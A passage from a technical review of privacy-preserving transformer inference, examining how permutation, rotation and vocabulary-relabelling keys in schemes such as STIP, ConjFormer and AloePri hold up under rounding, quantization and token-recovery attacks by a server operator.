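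The attack returns the tokens of each block without their order. To arrange them, Yi and colleagues used a public language model to search for the most probable sequence that uses exactly those tokens. On 602 prompts, the sentence embeddings of the reconstructed and original texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. So an attacker who can identify the tokens in a small block can often reconstruct most of the meaning, even when a shuffle hides the order perfectly.

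### Xu and colleagues at CVPR 2024

Earlier work had already used the fact that attention ignores token order, for example in networks for sets of points. Xu and colleagues, who presented their paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024, added permutations of the coordinates and extended both results to training. For a linear layer Y = XW, write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. The gradient with respect to W is X^T G, and under a shuffle of the tokens it becomes

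```
(PX)^T (PG) = X^T P^T P G = X^T G
```

The server can therefore train a model on shuffled tokens and end up with the same weights. If the client instead permutes the coordinates with a matrix T, the gradient X^T G becomes T^-1 (X^T G) T, so the weights remain permuted versions of the ordinary ones throughout training. This works because a permutation matrix's transpose is its inverse. Rotations have this property too, but Adam, the optimizer in most of the paper's experiments, rescales each gradient entry separately, which does not commute with rotations.

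Tests by Xu and colleagues confirm the algebra. The vision transformer ViT-Base classified 97.65% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly whether they shuffled its tokens, permuted its coordinates or did neither. A larger system that labels every pixel of an image also had identical scores in all three cases. Permuting the coordinates of BERT and GPT-2 left their accuracy on movie reviews unchanged, at 94.00% and 94.03% respectively. The only language model they tested with shuffled tokens was a two-layer BERT, which reached 76.5% after training with the shuffle and 76.4% without it. A permuted model does not work on ordinary input, where ViT-Base's accuracy fell to about 10%, the chance level for ten classes.

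To measure privacy, they had a client send embeddings of face photographs to a server that helped predict 40 attributes, such as hair colour. An attacker trained a network to reconstruct the photographs from the embeddings. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the reconstruction and the original, where 1 means the two are identical.

| Protection | Accuracy, without → with token shuffling | SSIM, without → with token shuffling |
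|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% → not tested | 0.645 → not tested |
| Gaussian noise | 88.8% → 88.8% | 0.457 → 0.167 |
| Low-pass filter | 90.1% → 90.2% | 0.450 → 0.110 |
| Batch shuffle, a 2022 scheme | 90.8% → 91.1% | 0.148 → 0.143 |

Shuffling made the reconstructions much worse without reducing accuracy. But the attacker's network had to produce the photograph directly from shuffled patches, without a separate step for putting them back in order. The reconstructions may therefore have been poor because the attack was weak.

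### Putting the patches back in order

In *Position Matters* (September 2026), Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi tested an attack that does sort the patches first. They used two vision transformers with the same architecture: ViT-B/16, trained to classify images, and MAE-B/16, trained to fill in missing parts of images. Both cut an image into 196 patches. The client runs the first k of 12 blocks, shuffles the resulting tokens and sends them to a server, which runs the rest.

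A conventional attack trains a convolutional network to turn the tokens of ViT-B/16 back into an image. It reached an average SSIM of 0.700 on tokens in their original order, but only 0.246 on shuffled tokens. Leggio and colleagues then trained a small transformer to predict each token's original place, using a quarter of the ImageNet training images. An attacker can produce this training data by running the images through the same model and shuffling the tokens. The attack puts each token in its most probable place. If two tokens are assigned the same place, it keeps the more confident prediction, and another network fills the gaps. The convolutional network then reconstructs the image.

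With this sorting step, the reconstructions for both models were about as good as those from unshuffled tokens at several split points. In the early layers, even a linear classifier could predict a token's position almost perfectly. The linear classifier did much worse in deeper layers, while the transformer stayed accurate in all of them.

The shuffle fails here because the position vectors that keep the model exact also let the server's operator recover each token's position. For BERT, the operator would not need to train a network if the client uses no coordinate key. Each input vector is the sum of a token embedding, one of 512 position vectors and one of two segment vectors, followed by a public normalization. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, there are about 31 million combinations, so the operator could try them all. A secret rotation would block this lookup. It would also block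 the sorting attack in the form that Leggio and colleagues tested, because the attacker could no longer produce matching training examples.

Leggio and colleagues' own defence removes the position vectors from the client's part of the model. The client then retrains its blocks one at a time so that the unchanged server part gives nearly, but not exactly, the same answers as before. In four settings with the split after 2 to 8 blocks, the defended ViT-B/16 classified 78.3% to 81.4% of images correctly, and the attack's SSIM was between 0.355 and 0.385. For MAE-B/16, the SSIM rose from 0.384 after two blocks to 0.501 after eight. They suspect that its training teaches the model to preserve spatial relations. Training the client's blocks to mislead a position predictor kept the SSIM for MAE-B/16 to at most 0.390, but lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points.

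### Relabelling the vocabulary

The vocabulary has no order that the model depends on, so relabelling it works for every architecture, including decoders with RoPE and a causal mask. Let Π be a secret s-by-s permutation matrix, where s is the size of the vocabulary, and let E be the embedding table. The client uploads

```
E → Π E          W_vocab → W_vocab Π^T
```

The client splits the text into tokens locally and replaces each token's number with its new label. The row under the new label in ΠE is the token's original embedding, so every vector inside the model is unchanged. The output layer returns the same scores in the new order, so the highest score belongs to the new label of the correct token. If the server samples tokens at random, each token keeps its probability, although the same random seed may pick a different token. Models that use one table for both the input embeddings and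 the output layer, such as GPT-2, need no special treatment, because (ΠE)^T = E^T Π^T.

This removes the main inconvenience of split inference, in which the client has to look up and send a vector for every generated token. The server can choose the next label, look up its vector and continue on its own until the answer is complete. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme called AloePri that uses relabelling for this reason.

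However, the server now holds both tables, and for an open model the originals are public. Without further protection, the operator can match the rows of the uploaded table to the public ones and recover Π. Adding a key T on the coordinates does not prevent this. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the final normalization's gains, which the client absorbs into the output matrix. The operator can multiply the two uploaded tables:

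```
(Π E T)(T^-1 D W_vocab Π^T)  =  Π (E D W_vocab) Π^T
```

Any invertible T cancels. Each diagonal entry of the result is the dot product of a token's embedding and its output weights. The operator can compute the same numbers from the public model and match labels to tokens by sorting both lists. If two numbers are too close to tell apart, the operator can compare the off-diagonal entries that pair those tokens with tokens already matched. Once Π is known, the operator can also solve for T from the embedding table, because E has d independent rows. An operator who compares weights can therefore undo an exact relabelling of an unmodified open model.

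Lin and colleagues respond by adding noise to both tables, so the model is no longer exact. In one test on Qwen2.5-14B, a matching attack recovered more than 30% of the tokens when the noise in the embedding table had half the standard deviation of the weights. In a separate comparison, the attack recovered 13.5% when the two standard deviations were equal.

### A substitution cipher with a large alphabet

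Even if the operator cannot use the weights, the labels themselves carry information. Take a vocabulary of five words, in which the client relabels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 4, 1, 5, 2, 3:

```
text            the   cat   sat   on   the   mat
token number     1     2     3     4    1     5
new label        4     1     5     2    4     3
```

The label 4 appears twice because "the" appears twice. Relabelling is the substitution cipher that Yuan and colleagues advise against, and it preserves how often each token occurs and which tokens follow one another. A server that generates text on its own usually also needs the label that marks the end of an answer. Many models begin every prompt with the same special token, which reveals another label.

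Lin and colleagues used two attacks to measure how much an attacker can learn from frequencies, with Chinese medical questions as the private text. The first matches labels to words that are about equally common in a public text. The second uses a transformer trained to decipher substitutions. They scored the transformer's output with BLEU-4, which measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

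| Public text available to the attacker | Correct token among 10 candidates | Correct token among 100 candidates | BLEU-4 of the deciphered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.14% | 1.01% | 0.01 |
| Other medical dialogues | 0.43% | 3.83% | 0.55 |
| Another part of the same dataset | 3.19% | 16.51% | 2.10 |

These rates are low compared with those of frequency analysis on ordinary ciphers, because an alphabet has a few dozen letters with clearly different frequencies, while a vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens, most of them rare and many about equally common. But the rates rise steeply as the public text becomes more similar to the private one. The labels also stay the same as long as the uploaded tables do, so the operator can combine counts from all of a client's prompts and answers. If the operator knows the plain text of a single prompt, it learns the label of every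 token in that prompt and can identify those tokens in all past and future texts under the same tables. New labels help only if the client also changes the coordinate key or the noise, because otherwise the operator can match the rows of the new embedding table to those of the old one.

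## Rounding and quantization: how exactly the invariances hold

The equations so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic this hardly matters, since the logits in Sweeney's tests changed by at most 0.000128 under allowed keys. Servers usually run models at 16 bits per number or fewer, where rounding can change the generated text.

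### Reordered sums and rounded products

The 32-bit format FP32 stores 23 binary digits after the leading one. The two common 16-bit formats store fewer: FP16 has 10 and BF16 has 7. BF16 therefore has no number between 1 and 1.0078, and the order of a sum can decide which of the two comes out. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give this example:

```
                              exact      BF16
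(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1         1.0043     1.0078
(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027         1.0043     1
```

In the first line, the small numbers add up to more than half the gap, so the total rounds up. In the second line, each is too small to change the total on its own.

A permutation key can change the rounding error in a matrix product, because the server adds the same d products in a different order. The weights keep their values, so storing them causes no new error. Sign flips cause none either, since a computer negates numbers exactly.

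A dense rotation adds its own rounding errors. Each entry of Q^T W is a sum of d products, and the client has to round these entries and the rotated embeddings before uploading the weights. Storing the key in BF16 also introduces error. BF16 stores 0.6 and 0.8 as 0.6016 and 0.8008, so the rotation [0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6] lengthens every vector by 0.16%. The client should therefore multiply in higher precision and round only the result. Bento and Seabra merge their rotations into the weights in FP32 for this reason.

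An experiment by Yuan, Li and colleagues shows how much the order of summation can matter in practice. They ran the same models on 12 hardware set-ups, which differed in the type and number of GPUs and in how many prompts the GPUs processed together. Like a permutation key, these differences change the order of the sums without changing the weights. The models always chose the highest-scoring token. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, a mathematics competition.

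| Model | Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | accuracy, in points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | answer length, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | accuracy, in points | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | answer length, in tokens | 119 | 50 | 0 |

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points. The DeepSeek model writes long chains of reasoning, which give a small error more chances to change a token. Even in FP32, that model's answer length still varied by 139 tokens on a larger set of problems.

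Few studies have tested actual keys at 16-bit precision. Sweeney applied a signed permutation to a Qwen2.5-1.5B sentiment classifier with BF16 weights, and the result changed for one of 872 test examples. Bento and Seabra compared the perplexity of fine-tuned models with and without rotations of the values and the feed-forward layer. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. In BF16 it was the same to two decimals, 9.56 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 4.08 for LLaMA2-7b. But perplexity is an average, so it can stay the same even when individual tokens change.

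### When a small error changes the chosen token

Let z_t be the highest logit and z_v the logit of some other token, and let e_t and e_v be the errors that rounding adds to them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition for the choice to change. Some token v must satisfy

```
e_v − e_t  >  z_t − z_v
```

Suppose the top two logits are 12.00 and 11.98, with errors of −0.015 and +0.010. They become 11.985 and 11.990, so the model picks the second token instead of the first. If no logit is off by more than E, the top token stays the same whenever the top two logits differ by more than 2E. For Sweeney's largest error, a gap above 0.000256 is enough.

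The errors are much larger in 16 bits. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama-1.1B in BF16 and in FP16, and the typical difference per logit was 0.026. The two runs produced different text on 59 of 100 mathematics prompts. In 30 of those cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts first differed. Ties are common because BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. They also cause a problem for a client who relabels the vocabulary, because software that breaks ties by choosing the lowest token number will pick a different token under the new labels.

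A client who keeps W_vocab can compute the last matrix product in FP32. Du and colleagues did this whenever the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart, which raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63%. This does not remove the errors from the blocks, which run on the server.

### Permutations and the scale of the rounding

Quantization rounds much more coarsely. A simple 4-bit scheme computes a scale by dividing the largest absolute value in a vector by 7. It then divides the vector by the scale, rounds each coordinate to a whole number between −7 and 7, and multiplies by the scale again.

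If one scale covers the whole vector, a permutation commutes with this rounding, because reordering does not change the largest value and each coordinate is rounded on its own. Sign flips commute with it for the same reason.

Many formats set a separate scale for each block of coordinates, so that one extreme value spoils only its own block. Bouquet and colleagues use MXFP4, in which 32 neighbouring coordinates share a scale. Here a permutation can fail, because it can move a coordinate into a block with a different scale. The following example uses the simple scheme with blocks of two:

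```
                          original order           coordinates 2 and 3 swapped
vector                    (7, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3)      (7, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.3)
scales                    1 and 0.1                1 and 0.057
rounded                   (7, 0   | 0.7, 0.3)      (7, 1   | 0.4, 0.29)
back in original order    (7, 0, 0.7, 0.3)         (7, 0.4, 1, 0.29)
```

The client can avoid this by moving only whole blocks and reordering coordinates only within a block. With 4,096 coordinates in blocks of 32, the number of such permutations has about 4,750 digits, compared with 13,000 for all permutations.

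### Rotations never commute with rounding in general

A rotation changes the coordinates themselves, and with them the largest value. Take (7, 0.4) and the 45-degree rotation:

```
round directly                  (7, 0.4)  →  (7, 0)
rotate, round, rotate back      (7, 0.4)  →  (4.67, 5.23)  →  (4.49, 5.23)  →  (6.87, 0.53)
```

The two results differ, so the rounded model no longer computes the same function under the key. In this example the rotation also reduces the rounding error. Direct rounding is off by 0.4 and sets the small coordinate to zero, while rotating, rounding and rotating back is off by 0.18.

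Bento and Seabra give the general reason. Rounding changes each coordinate by at most half the scale, and the scale is proportional to the largest coordinate. A rotation preserves a vector's length but can spread it over more coordinates. At best, all d coordinates end up with the same magnitude, which is the vector's length divided by √d. For a vector that lies almost entirely along one of 4,096 axes, this would shrink the largest coordinate by a factor of 64. Real models have such vectors, or nearly such vectors, because a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values. But the same rotation applies to all tokens, so it cannot reach the best case for each of them.

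*QuaRot* used this in 2024. It flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates of the residual stream, then rotates the stream with a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. It also adds Hadamard steps inside the blocks, some of which the server must run as separate operations. The table shows perplexities for LLaMA-2 after rounding weights, activations and the key-value cache. The last row is for SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates without mixing them.

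| Version | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| Hadamard rotation, 8 bits | 5.50 | 4.90 | 3.33 |
| Hadamard rotation, 4 bits | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |
| Random rotation, 4 bits | 7.45 | 5.84 | 4.07 |
| SmoothQuant, 4 bits | 83.12 | 35.88 | not given |

Rounding to 8 bits loses almost no accuracy. Without rounding, all the rotated models would give the same outputs, but at 4 bits the choice of rotation matters. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied 100 random rotations to LLaMA-2 7B, rounded weights and activations to 4 bits, and tested each version on eight sets of reasoning questions. The best and worst rotations differed by 13 points in average accuracy. Random Hadamard matrices did better overall but still differed by up to 6 points.

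Liu and colleagues therefore train the rotation to minimize the loss of the rounded model, with the weights fixed. In one comparison, random rotations averaged 49.4% and random Hadamard matrices 59.0%. Training from either starting point raised the average to about 62%. With their full method, the 4-bit LLaMA-2 7B scored 64.0%, compared with 66.9% for the original.

*Gauge Quant* trains its rotations alongside the model by penalizing a smooth approximation of the largest coordinate. With 4-bit weights and unrounded activations, perplexity fell from 11.16 to 5.45 for LLaMA-2 7B and from 25.62 to 16.76 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The evidence is weaker than for the two older methods. Bento and Seabra measured perplexity on a single passage of 2,048 tokens. When activations were also rounded to 4 bits, LLaMA-2's average accuracy on reasoning questions was slightly lower with the learned rotation (59.4%)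 than without any rotation (60.4%).

Accuracy varies between random rotations, so a client that changes its secret key can make a 4-bit model noticeably better or worse. The client can draw 100 keys and keep the best, which reduces secrecy by less than 7 bits. Switching to Hadamard matrices for their better accuracy weakens secrecy much more, because the matrix H is public and only the d random signs are secret. If the signs follow the rotation, the server receives eH with some signs flipped for a token with embedding e. The operator can compute eH for every row of a public embedding table and find the match by ignoring the signs. If the signs come before the rotation, the operator can undo H and then compare the result with each row e in the same way.

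### Models published in 4 or 8 bits

When a model is available only in quantized form, or the client has room only for that form, the weights already lie on the rounding grid. The pair (7, 3) fits a 4-bit grid with scale 1 exactly, but the 45-degree rotation turns it into (2.83, 7.07), which does not. Quantizing it again and rotating back gives (7.14, 2.86). The client therefore cannot rotate a published 4-bit or 8-bit model exactly. It has to convert the weights to a finer format, rotate them and quantize them again, which changes the outputs.

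*QuaRot*'s figures suggest that the change is small at 8 bits, but they are for models quantized from 16-bit weights. A client who starts from 4-bit weights adds the new error to the one already there. Rotating the 16-bit original, if there is one, and quantizing once is better. The client could also leave the rotated weights in 16 bits, which keeps the error small but takes four times the memory of a 4-bit model. Permutations avoid the problem because the client can reorder the stored whole numbers together with their scales, within the limits that blocks impose.

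A rotation also changes the result if the server rounds activations to 4 or 8 bits as it runs, even when the weights are in 16 bits.

### Testing an implementation

Accuracy is a poor test of whether a key works. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B from BF16 to FP16, its accuracy on 100 problems went from 27% to 28%, but 19 answers changed between right and wrong. The same experiments also show that requiring identical text is too strict a test in 16 bits. Comparing logits in FP32, before any quantization, avoids both problems.

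Sweeney's protocol is a good basis. It switches off TF32, a GPU mode that shortens the inputs of 32-bit matrix products to 10 binary digits, and requests deterministic GPU operations. Sweeney treats a logit change of about 0.0001 as the limit for a pass. A fixed limit is somewhat arbitrary, since Llama-2's 0.000128 already exceeds it, and a client can measure the rounding noise directly instead. A fuller test would go like this:

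1. Run the original model twice with different batch sizes. The difference in the logits is the noise that the hardware causes without any key.
2. Run the model under several random allowed keys. The differences should be of about the same size as the noise, or a few times larger for rotations.
3. Run it under a key that should fail, such as independent sign flips for LayerNorm or a rotation of the hidden units for GeLU. The logits should change by far more. If they don't, the test is probably not applying the key at all.
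4. After each sublayer, remove the key from the residual stream and compare the result with the original stream. A wrong weight or a forgotten bias shows up as a sudden jump at the sublayer that contains it, whereas rounding error grows gradually.

If it is unclear whether a difference comes from rounding or from a mistake in the algebra, the client can repeat the run in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors then shrink by a factor of about 500 million, while the effect of a mistake in the algebra stays as large as before. Rounding errors won't shrink as much if the code converts some layers back to 32 bits.

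Short prompts can also hide errors. With a single token, the softmax has only one score and always returns 1, so even completely wrong query and key vectors don't change the output. Prompts of a few tokens can still hide errors in the handling of RoPE. In a head of width 128, the rotation angles of the two slowest rotary planes differ by only 0.00018 radians over ten tokens, so a secret key that wrongly swaps these planes barely changes the logits. Over 10,000 tokens the difference grows to 0.18 radians, and the mistake becomes easy to see.

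## Published schemes checked operation by operation

STIP, ConjFormer, AloePri and GELO run large transformers on hardware whose operator should not learn the text. STIP and ConjFormer take their keys from the exact groups. AloePri accepts small errors so that the server can look up embeddings and choose tokens on its own. GELO mixes tokens instead of coordinates and leaves every operation that doesn't work on mixed tokens to trusted hardware.

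### STIP: permutations from a third party

Yuan and colleagues proposed STIP in 2023 after fine-tuning open models for a campus security chatbot and an assistant in car cabins. They could train the models but not run them for many users, so they rented servers. STIP is therefore designed to hide the developer's weights and the users' text from the server. Users receive the embedding table, the input permutation P and the permutation of the vocabulary scores. The developer draws three more permutations for each block and shares them with nobody.

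The proof in the 2026 version follows one block in the original layout, with a normalization after each addition. Write H for the table after the first normalization:

```
queries           XP · P^T W_Q P_1                 =  Q P_1
key vectors       XP · P^T W_K P_1                 =  K P_1
values            XP · P^T W_V P_2                 =  V P_2
scores            (Q P_1)(K P_1)^T                 =  Q K^T
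attention         A V P_2 · P_2^T W_O P            =  A V W_O P
normalization     LayerNorm(XP + A V W_O P)        =  H P
hidden units      ReLU(HP · P^T W_1 P_3)           =  ReLU(H W_1) P_3
output            ReLU(H W_1) P_3 · P_3^T W_2 P    =  ReLU(H W_1) W_2 P
```

The second addition and normalization give YP, which is the next block's input. The developer also reorders the gains and offsets by P. In exact arithmetic, the block computes the same thing as the original.

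The proof treats attention as a single head of width d. With several heads, P_1 and P_2 must not move single coordinates from one head to another, and with RoPE, P_1 can't reorder anything inside a head. Yuan and colleagues give no rule for either case, although LLaMA2 has both several heads and RoPE. Their rule for SwiGLU contains a mistake: it permutes the up projection but not the gate. Take two hidden units with activated gate values (0.731, −0.269) and up values (2, 3):

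```
correct product                  (1.462, −0.807)
only the up values swapped       (0.731, −0.269) ⊙ (3, 2)  =  (2.193, −0.538)
back in original order           (−0.538, 2.193)
```

Permuting the gate in the same way, as ConjFormer does, corrects this.

Yuan and colleagues compared the permuted and original versions of 16 models with 4 million to 70 billion parameters, using 10,000 samples for each. The top prediction was the same every time. Random permutations under the printed rules could not have produced this result for LLaMA2, so the tested code must have followed other rules or left some permutations out. The GPT-2 code in the paper's appendix omits all the inner permutations for simplicity. The output is still correct without them, but the server computes the true queries, values and hidden units.

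STIP's speed depends mostly on the network. LLaMA2-7b took about 12 milliseconds per token without protection, 30 with STIP over a wired connection and 510 with STIP over a wireless one. With 100 prompts in a batch, the server processed 3,738 tokens per second. The reported speed of Puma, a cryptographic system, is 0.0033 tokens per second for the same model in a different setting.

Yuan and colleagues also ran STIP for three months in a chatbot that answers questions about private documents. The chatbot used their own 70-billion-parameter model and processed more than 100 million tokens. Latency rose by 12%, to about 105 milliseconds per token, and nobody reported a privacy incident. The lack of reports is weak evidence of secrecy, because an operator who only reads the server's memory does nothing that users would notice.

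Yuan and colleagues measured leakage by the distance correlation between original and permuted embeddings, which is near zero for unrelated data. It fell from 0.14 at 128 coordinates to 0.017 at 8,192. But a permuted vector still contains the same numbers. An operator who obtains the embedding table, for example by registering as a user, can sort the coordinates of each LLaMA2 input vector and look for the table row with the same sorted values. Yuan and colleagues suggest giving groups of users separate keys to defend against a server that poses as a user, but this doesn't prevent the attack because sorting works under any permutation.

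A variant of STIP protects the weights against a user who colludes with the server. Trusted hardware looks up the embeddings and multiplies each token's vector by a fresh random number. In an attack on GPT-2 embeddings, a linear model quickly learned to imitate a fixed permutation but did not improve when fresh random numbers were used. The trusted steps increase the running time by 2.6% to 9.4%. The first normalization after an addition removes the random factors, so most of the server's activations are still only permuted.

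None of this works for an unmodified open model because, as Belikov and Fedotov point out, anyone who knows both W and P^T W can solve for P.

### ConjFormer: a rotation that needs private weights

ConjFormer has no third party. The client starts from a public model, fine-tunes it in private and draws all the keys:

| Place in the model | Key |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | one orthogonal matrix T for all blocks |
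| Queries and key vectors | an orthogonal matrix per head, or one angle per rotary plane in Llama |
| Values | an orthogonal matrix per head |
| Hidden feed-forward units | a permutation per block |

As in ordinary split inference, the client keeps the embedding table, and here also the output matrix.

Yukhimchuk and colleagues make the normalization compatible with T by giving it one gain for all coordinates. This changes the model, so they pretrained the original and the changed version from scratch on the same web text for 100,000 steps. They then fine-tuned both on medical abstracts and attacked them. In the table, a token counts as recovered if it was among the attacker's ten best candidates.

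| Model | Perplexity after pretraining, original → ConjFormer | Increase | Recovery, original | Recovery, ConjFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 19.77 → 20.16 | 1.97% | 35.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15.75 → 15.88 | 0.83% | 39.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 15.63 → 15.65 | 0.13% | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.36 → 15.40 | 0.26% | 16.8% | 1.3% |

Pretraining from scratch is not necessary. Yukhimchuk and colleagues replaced the normalizations in public models, and perplexity returned to its previous level within 2,000 training steps. Algebraically, even this brief training is unnecessary, because a client can absorb the original gains instead.

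Secrecy, however, does depend on training. An orthogonal key preserves the length of every embedding, and in the public models almost every token has a length of its own. Before fine-tuning, an attack that compares lengths therefore identifies nearly 100% of tokens. The uploaded weights are just as revealing. With O for the key on the queries and key vectors, the operator can form the product

```
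(T^T W_Q O)(T^T W_K O)^T  =  T^T (W_Q W_K^T) T
```

in which O has cancelled. If the weights are public, the operator also knows the matrix in brackets. Adding each matrix to its own transpose makes both symmetric, and the eigenvectors of the two sums then differ only by T. Matching them by eigenvalue gives T up to signs, which the products from other blocks can settle.

Fine-tuning changes W_Q and W_K, so the eigenvalues no longer match exactly. Yukhimchuk and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate they used when replacing the normalizations, to move the weights far enough from the public ones. After this training, comparing lengths recovered no tokens. Their strongest attack used 2,500 steps of gradient descent to search for the T that best fits the products from all blocks. The table shows its low recovery rates.

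Those rates show only that this search failed, possibly because it got stuck far from the best T. Each run tested only 128 tokens, so 1.3% is fewer than two tokens per run. A stronger search, or one that starts from the permuted feed-forward units, might do better.

It is also unclear how much the high learning rate harms the model. On medical abstracts, ConjFormer's perplexity after fine-tuning was between 1.0% lower and 0.4% higher than the original architecture's. But both versions had the same aggressive training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, and it doesn't cover other kinds of text. The client also needs enough hardware to train the whole model, which takes more memory than running it.

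Drawing new keys does not replace further training, because the operator can compute a fingerprint of each token that does not depend on the keys. The operator runs a received vector through the model as a one-token input and records the token's attention score with itself in every head, which gives 144 numbers for the smallest GPT-2. The operator can collect these fingerprints over time and try to match them to the vocabulary. In tests by Yukhimchuk and colleagues, further fine-tuning changed the fingerprints enough to make matching much less accurate.

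### AloePri: approximate keys and a relabelled vocabulary

STIP and ConjFormer need a round trip for every generated token. AloePri, which Lin and colleagues designed to run on standard serving software, avoids this by relabelling the vocabulary. The client scrambles an open model once, uploads all of it, including the embedding table and output matrix, and keeps only the list of labels.

Exact keys alone would expose the labels, so AloePri adds random noise to the embedding table and the output matrix. By default, the noise's standard deviation is 100% of the weights' standard deviation in the embedding table and 20% in the output matrix. The model can tolerate this because random vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost perpendicular. A row with equally strong noise added still has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with its original and close to zero with an unrelated row.

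The keys on the residual stream also differ from those in the exact schemes. They enlarge each vector from d to d + 2h coordinates, with h = 128 by default. A key P has a partner Q that removes it:

```
                                   [ B^-1 ]
P = [ B  C  E ] Z        Q = Z^T   [ F    ]        PQ = B B^-1 + CF + ED = I
                                   [ D    ]
```

B is an orthogonal matrix plus 0.3 times a random matrix, and the orthogonal matrix Z mixes the enlarged coordinates. The client draws E and F with low rank, so many choices of C and D satisfy CF = 0 and ED = 0. The client can use a new C for each matrix that writes to the stream and a new D for each that reads from it.

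This gets around the rule that one key must run through the whole stream. Here is the smallest case, with d = 1, h = 2 and no mixing by Z:

```
x = 3  under  (1, 4, −4, 1, 2)      (3, 12, −12, 3, 6)
u = 2  under  (1, 1, −1, 1, 2)      (2, 2, −2, 2, 4)
sum on the server                   (5, 14, −14, 5, 10)
partner  (1, 1, 1, 2, −1)           5 + 14 − 14 + 10 − 10 = 5
```

The sum is not x + u under either key, yet the partner still recovers 5. The rule is based on the assumption that the sum must have a single d-by-d key, but here the sum only has to give the right result when it is multiplied by a later matrix.

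The error enters at RMSNorm. These keys change vector lengths, by factors of about 6.2 and 2.8 in the example, so the server divides by the wrong number. AloePri corrects this with a constant gain κ, the average of ‖xP‖/‖x‖ over random inputs. This ratio varies by token, so the result is only approximate. The printed formula for the constant also omits a factor of sqrt(d/(d + 2h)), about 0.97 for d = 4,096.

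The remaining operations are partly exact:

- **Values and feed-forward units:** The values take a random invertible matrix. The hidden units take a permutation, with extra scales on the up projection. Both are exact.
- **Queries and key vectors:** Each rotary plane gets an exact rotation and scale. The client then shuffles neighbouring planes within windows of up to eight, which gives them slightly wrong speeds. The error grows with the distance between tokens, and the benchmarks below consist mostly of short questions.
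- **Router:** In mixture-of-experts models, the client scales each expert's column of the router matrix to the same length before shuffling the experts. This can change which experts the router picks, unless the columns had equal lengths already.

Lin and colleagues combine these parts with three rules. Let e be a bound on the average distance between the server's result and the correct result under the key:

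```
one part after another        e  ≤  M·e_1 + e_2
parts side by side            e  ≤  e_1 + e_2
parts added together          e  ≤  e_1 + e_2
```

The keys must agree wherever two parts meet. M is the largest factor by which the second part can magnify a difference in its input. If all the errors are zero, the scheme is exact. Otherwise, the factors M multiply from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers could double an error, the total factor would be about four billion, so the rules alone do not guarantee useful accuracy.

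The measured losses are much smaller. The table gives accuracy on MMLU (knowledge questions) and PIQA (everyday physics), and the share of tokens an attack recovers by matching the uploaded weights to the public ones.

| Model | MMLU, original → AloePri | PIQA, original → AloePri | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 65.9% → 63.5% | 80.7% → 78.9% | 2.57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 671B | 91.7% → 90.7% | 83.8% → 81.0% | 4.80% |
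| Qwen3-MoE 30B | 84.8% → 84.5% | 89.6% → 82.2% | 5.91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 78.9% → 79.2% | 88.1% → 88.8% | 12.36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.6% → 86.2% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 19.64% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.6% → 84.6% | 89.7% → 90.3% | 25.05% |

Lin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus had a relative loss of 0 to 3.5% across five benchmarks and that the attack recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. Other models did worse on one measure or the other. Qwen3-MoE lost more than seven points on PIQA, and the attack recovered a quarter of the tokens from Qwen3 14B. Recovery of names, addresses and similar personal details stayed below 3% for every model.

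Methods that change only the text lose far more accuracy. On Qwen2.5-14B, a word-replacement method called SANTEXT reduced MMLU accuracy from 82.0% to 51.1% and left 62.9% of tokens readable. AloePri scored 80.6%, and the best of five attacks on it recovered 13.5% of tokens.

Another attack reconstructs prompts from the server's internal values. With noise as the only protection, it recovered 40% of tokens from the hidden vectors and 87% from the attention scores. Adding the key matrices reduced recovery from the hidden vectors to 0.8% but didn't change recovery from the scores, because the key matrices cancel there. Both rates fell to zero once the client also shuffled the heads and rotary planes. Shuffling heads changes only the order of the score tables, so an attacker who first works out which head is which might still recover tokens.

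AloePri also guarantees a form of differential privacy, which limits how much the server's view can differ between two texts. The limit is expressed as a number ε, usually in the single digits for useful guarantees. The theorem assumes that the client may replace some tokens at random before relabelling. Without this replacement, ε is (n − 1)·ε_2, where n is the vocabulary size and ε_2 depends on the noise. At the default noise level, ε_2 is at least about 5n, because the largest squared singular value of the embedding table is at least n times the variance of its entries. For 100,000 tokens, ε is then at least 49 billion. If the client does replace tokens, the replacement has its own ε, which the rest of AloePri lowers by a negligible amount. The evidence for AloePri's secrecy therefore comes from the attack tests.

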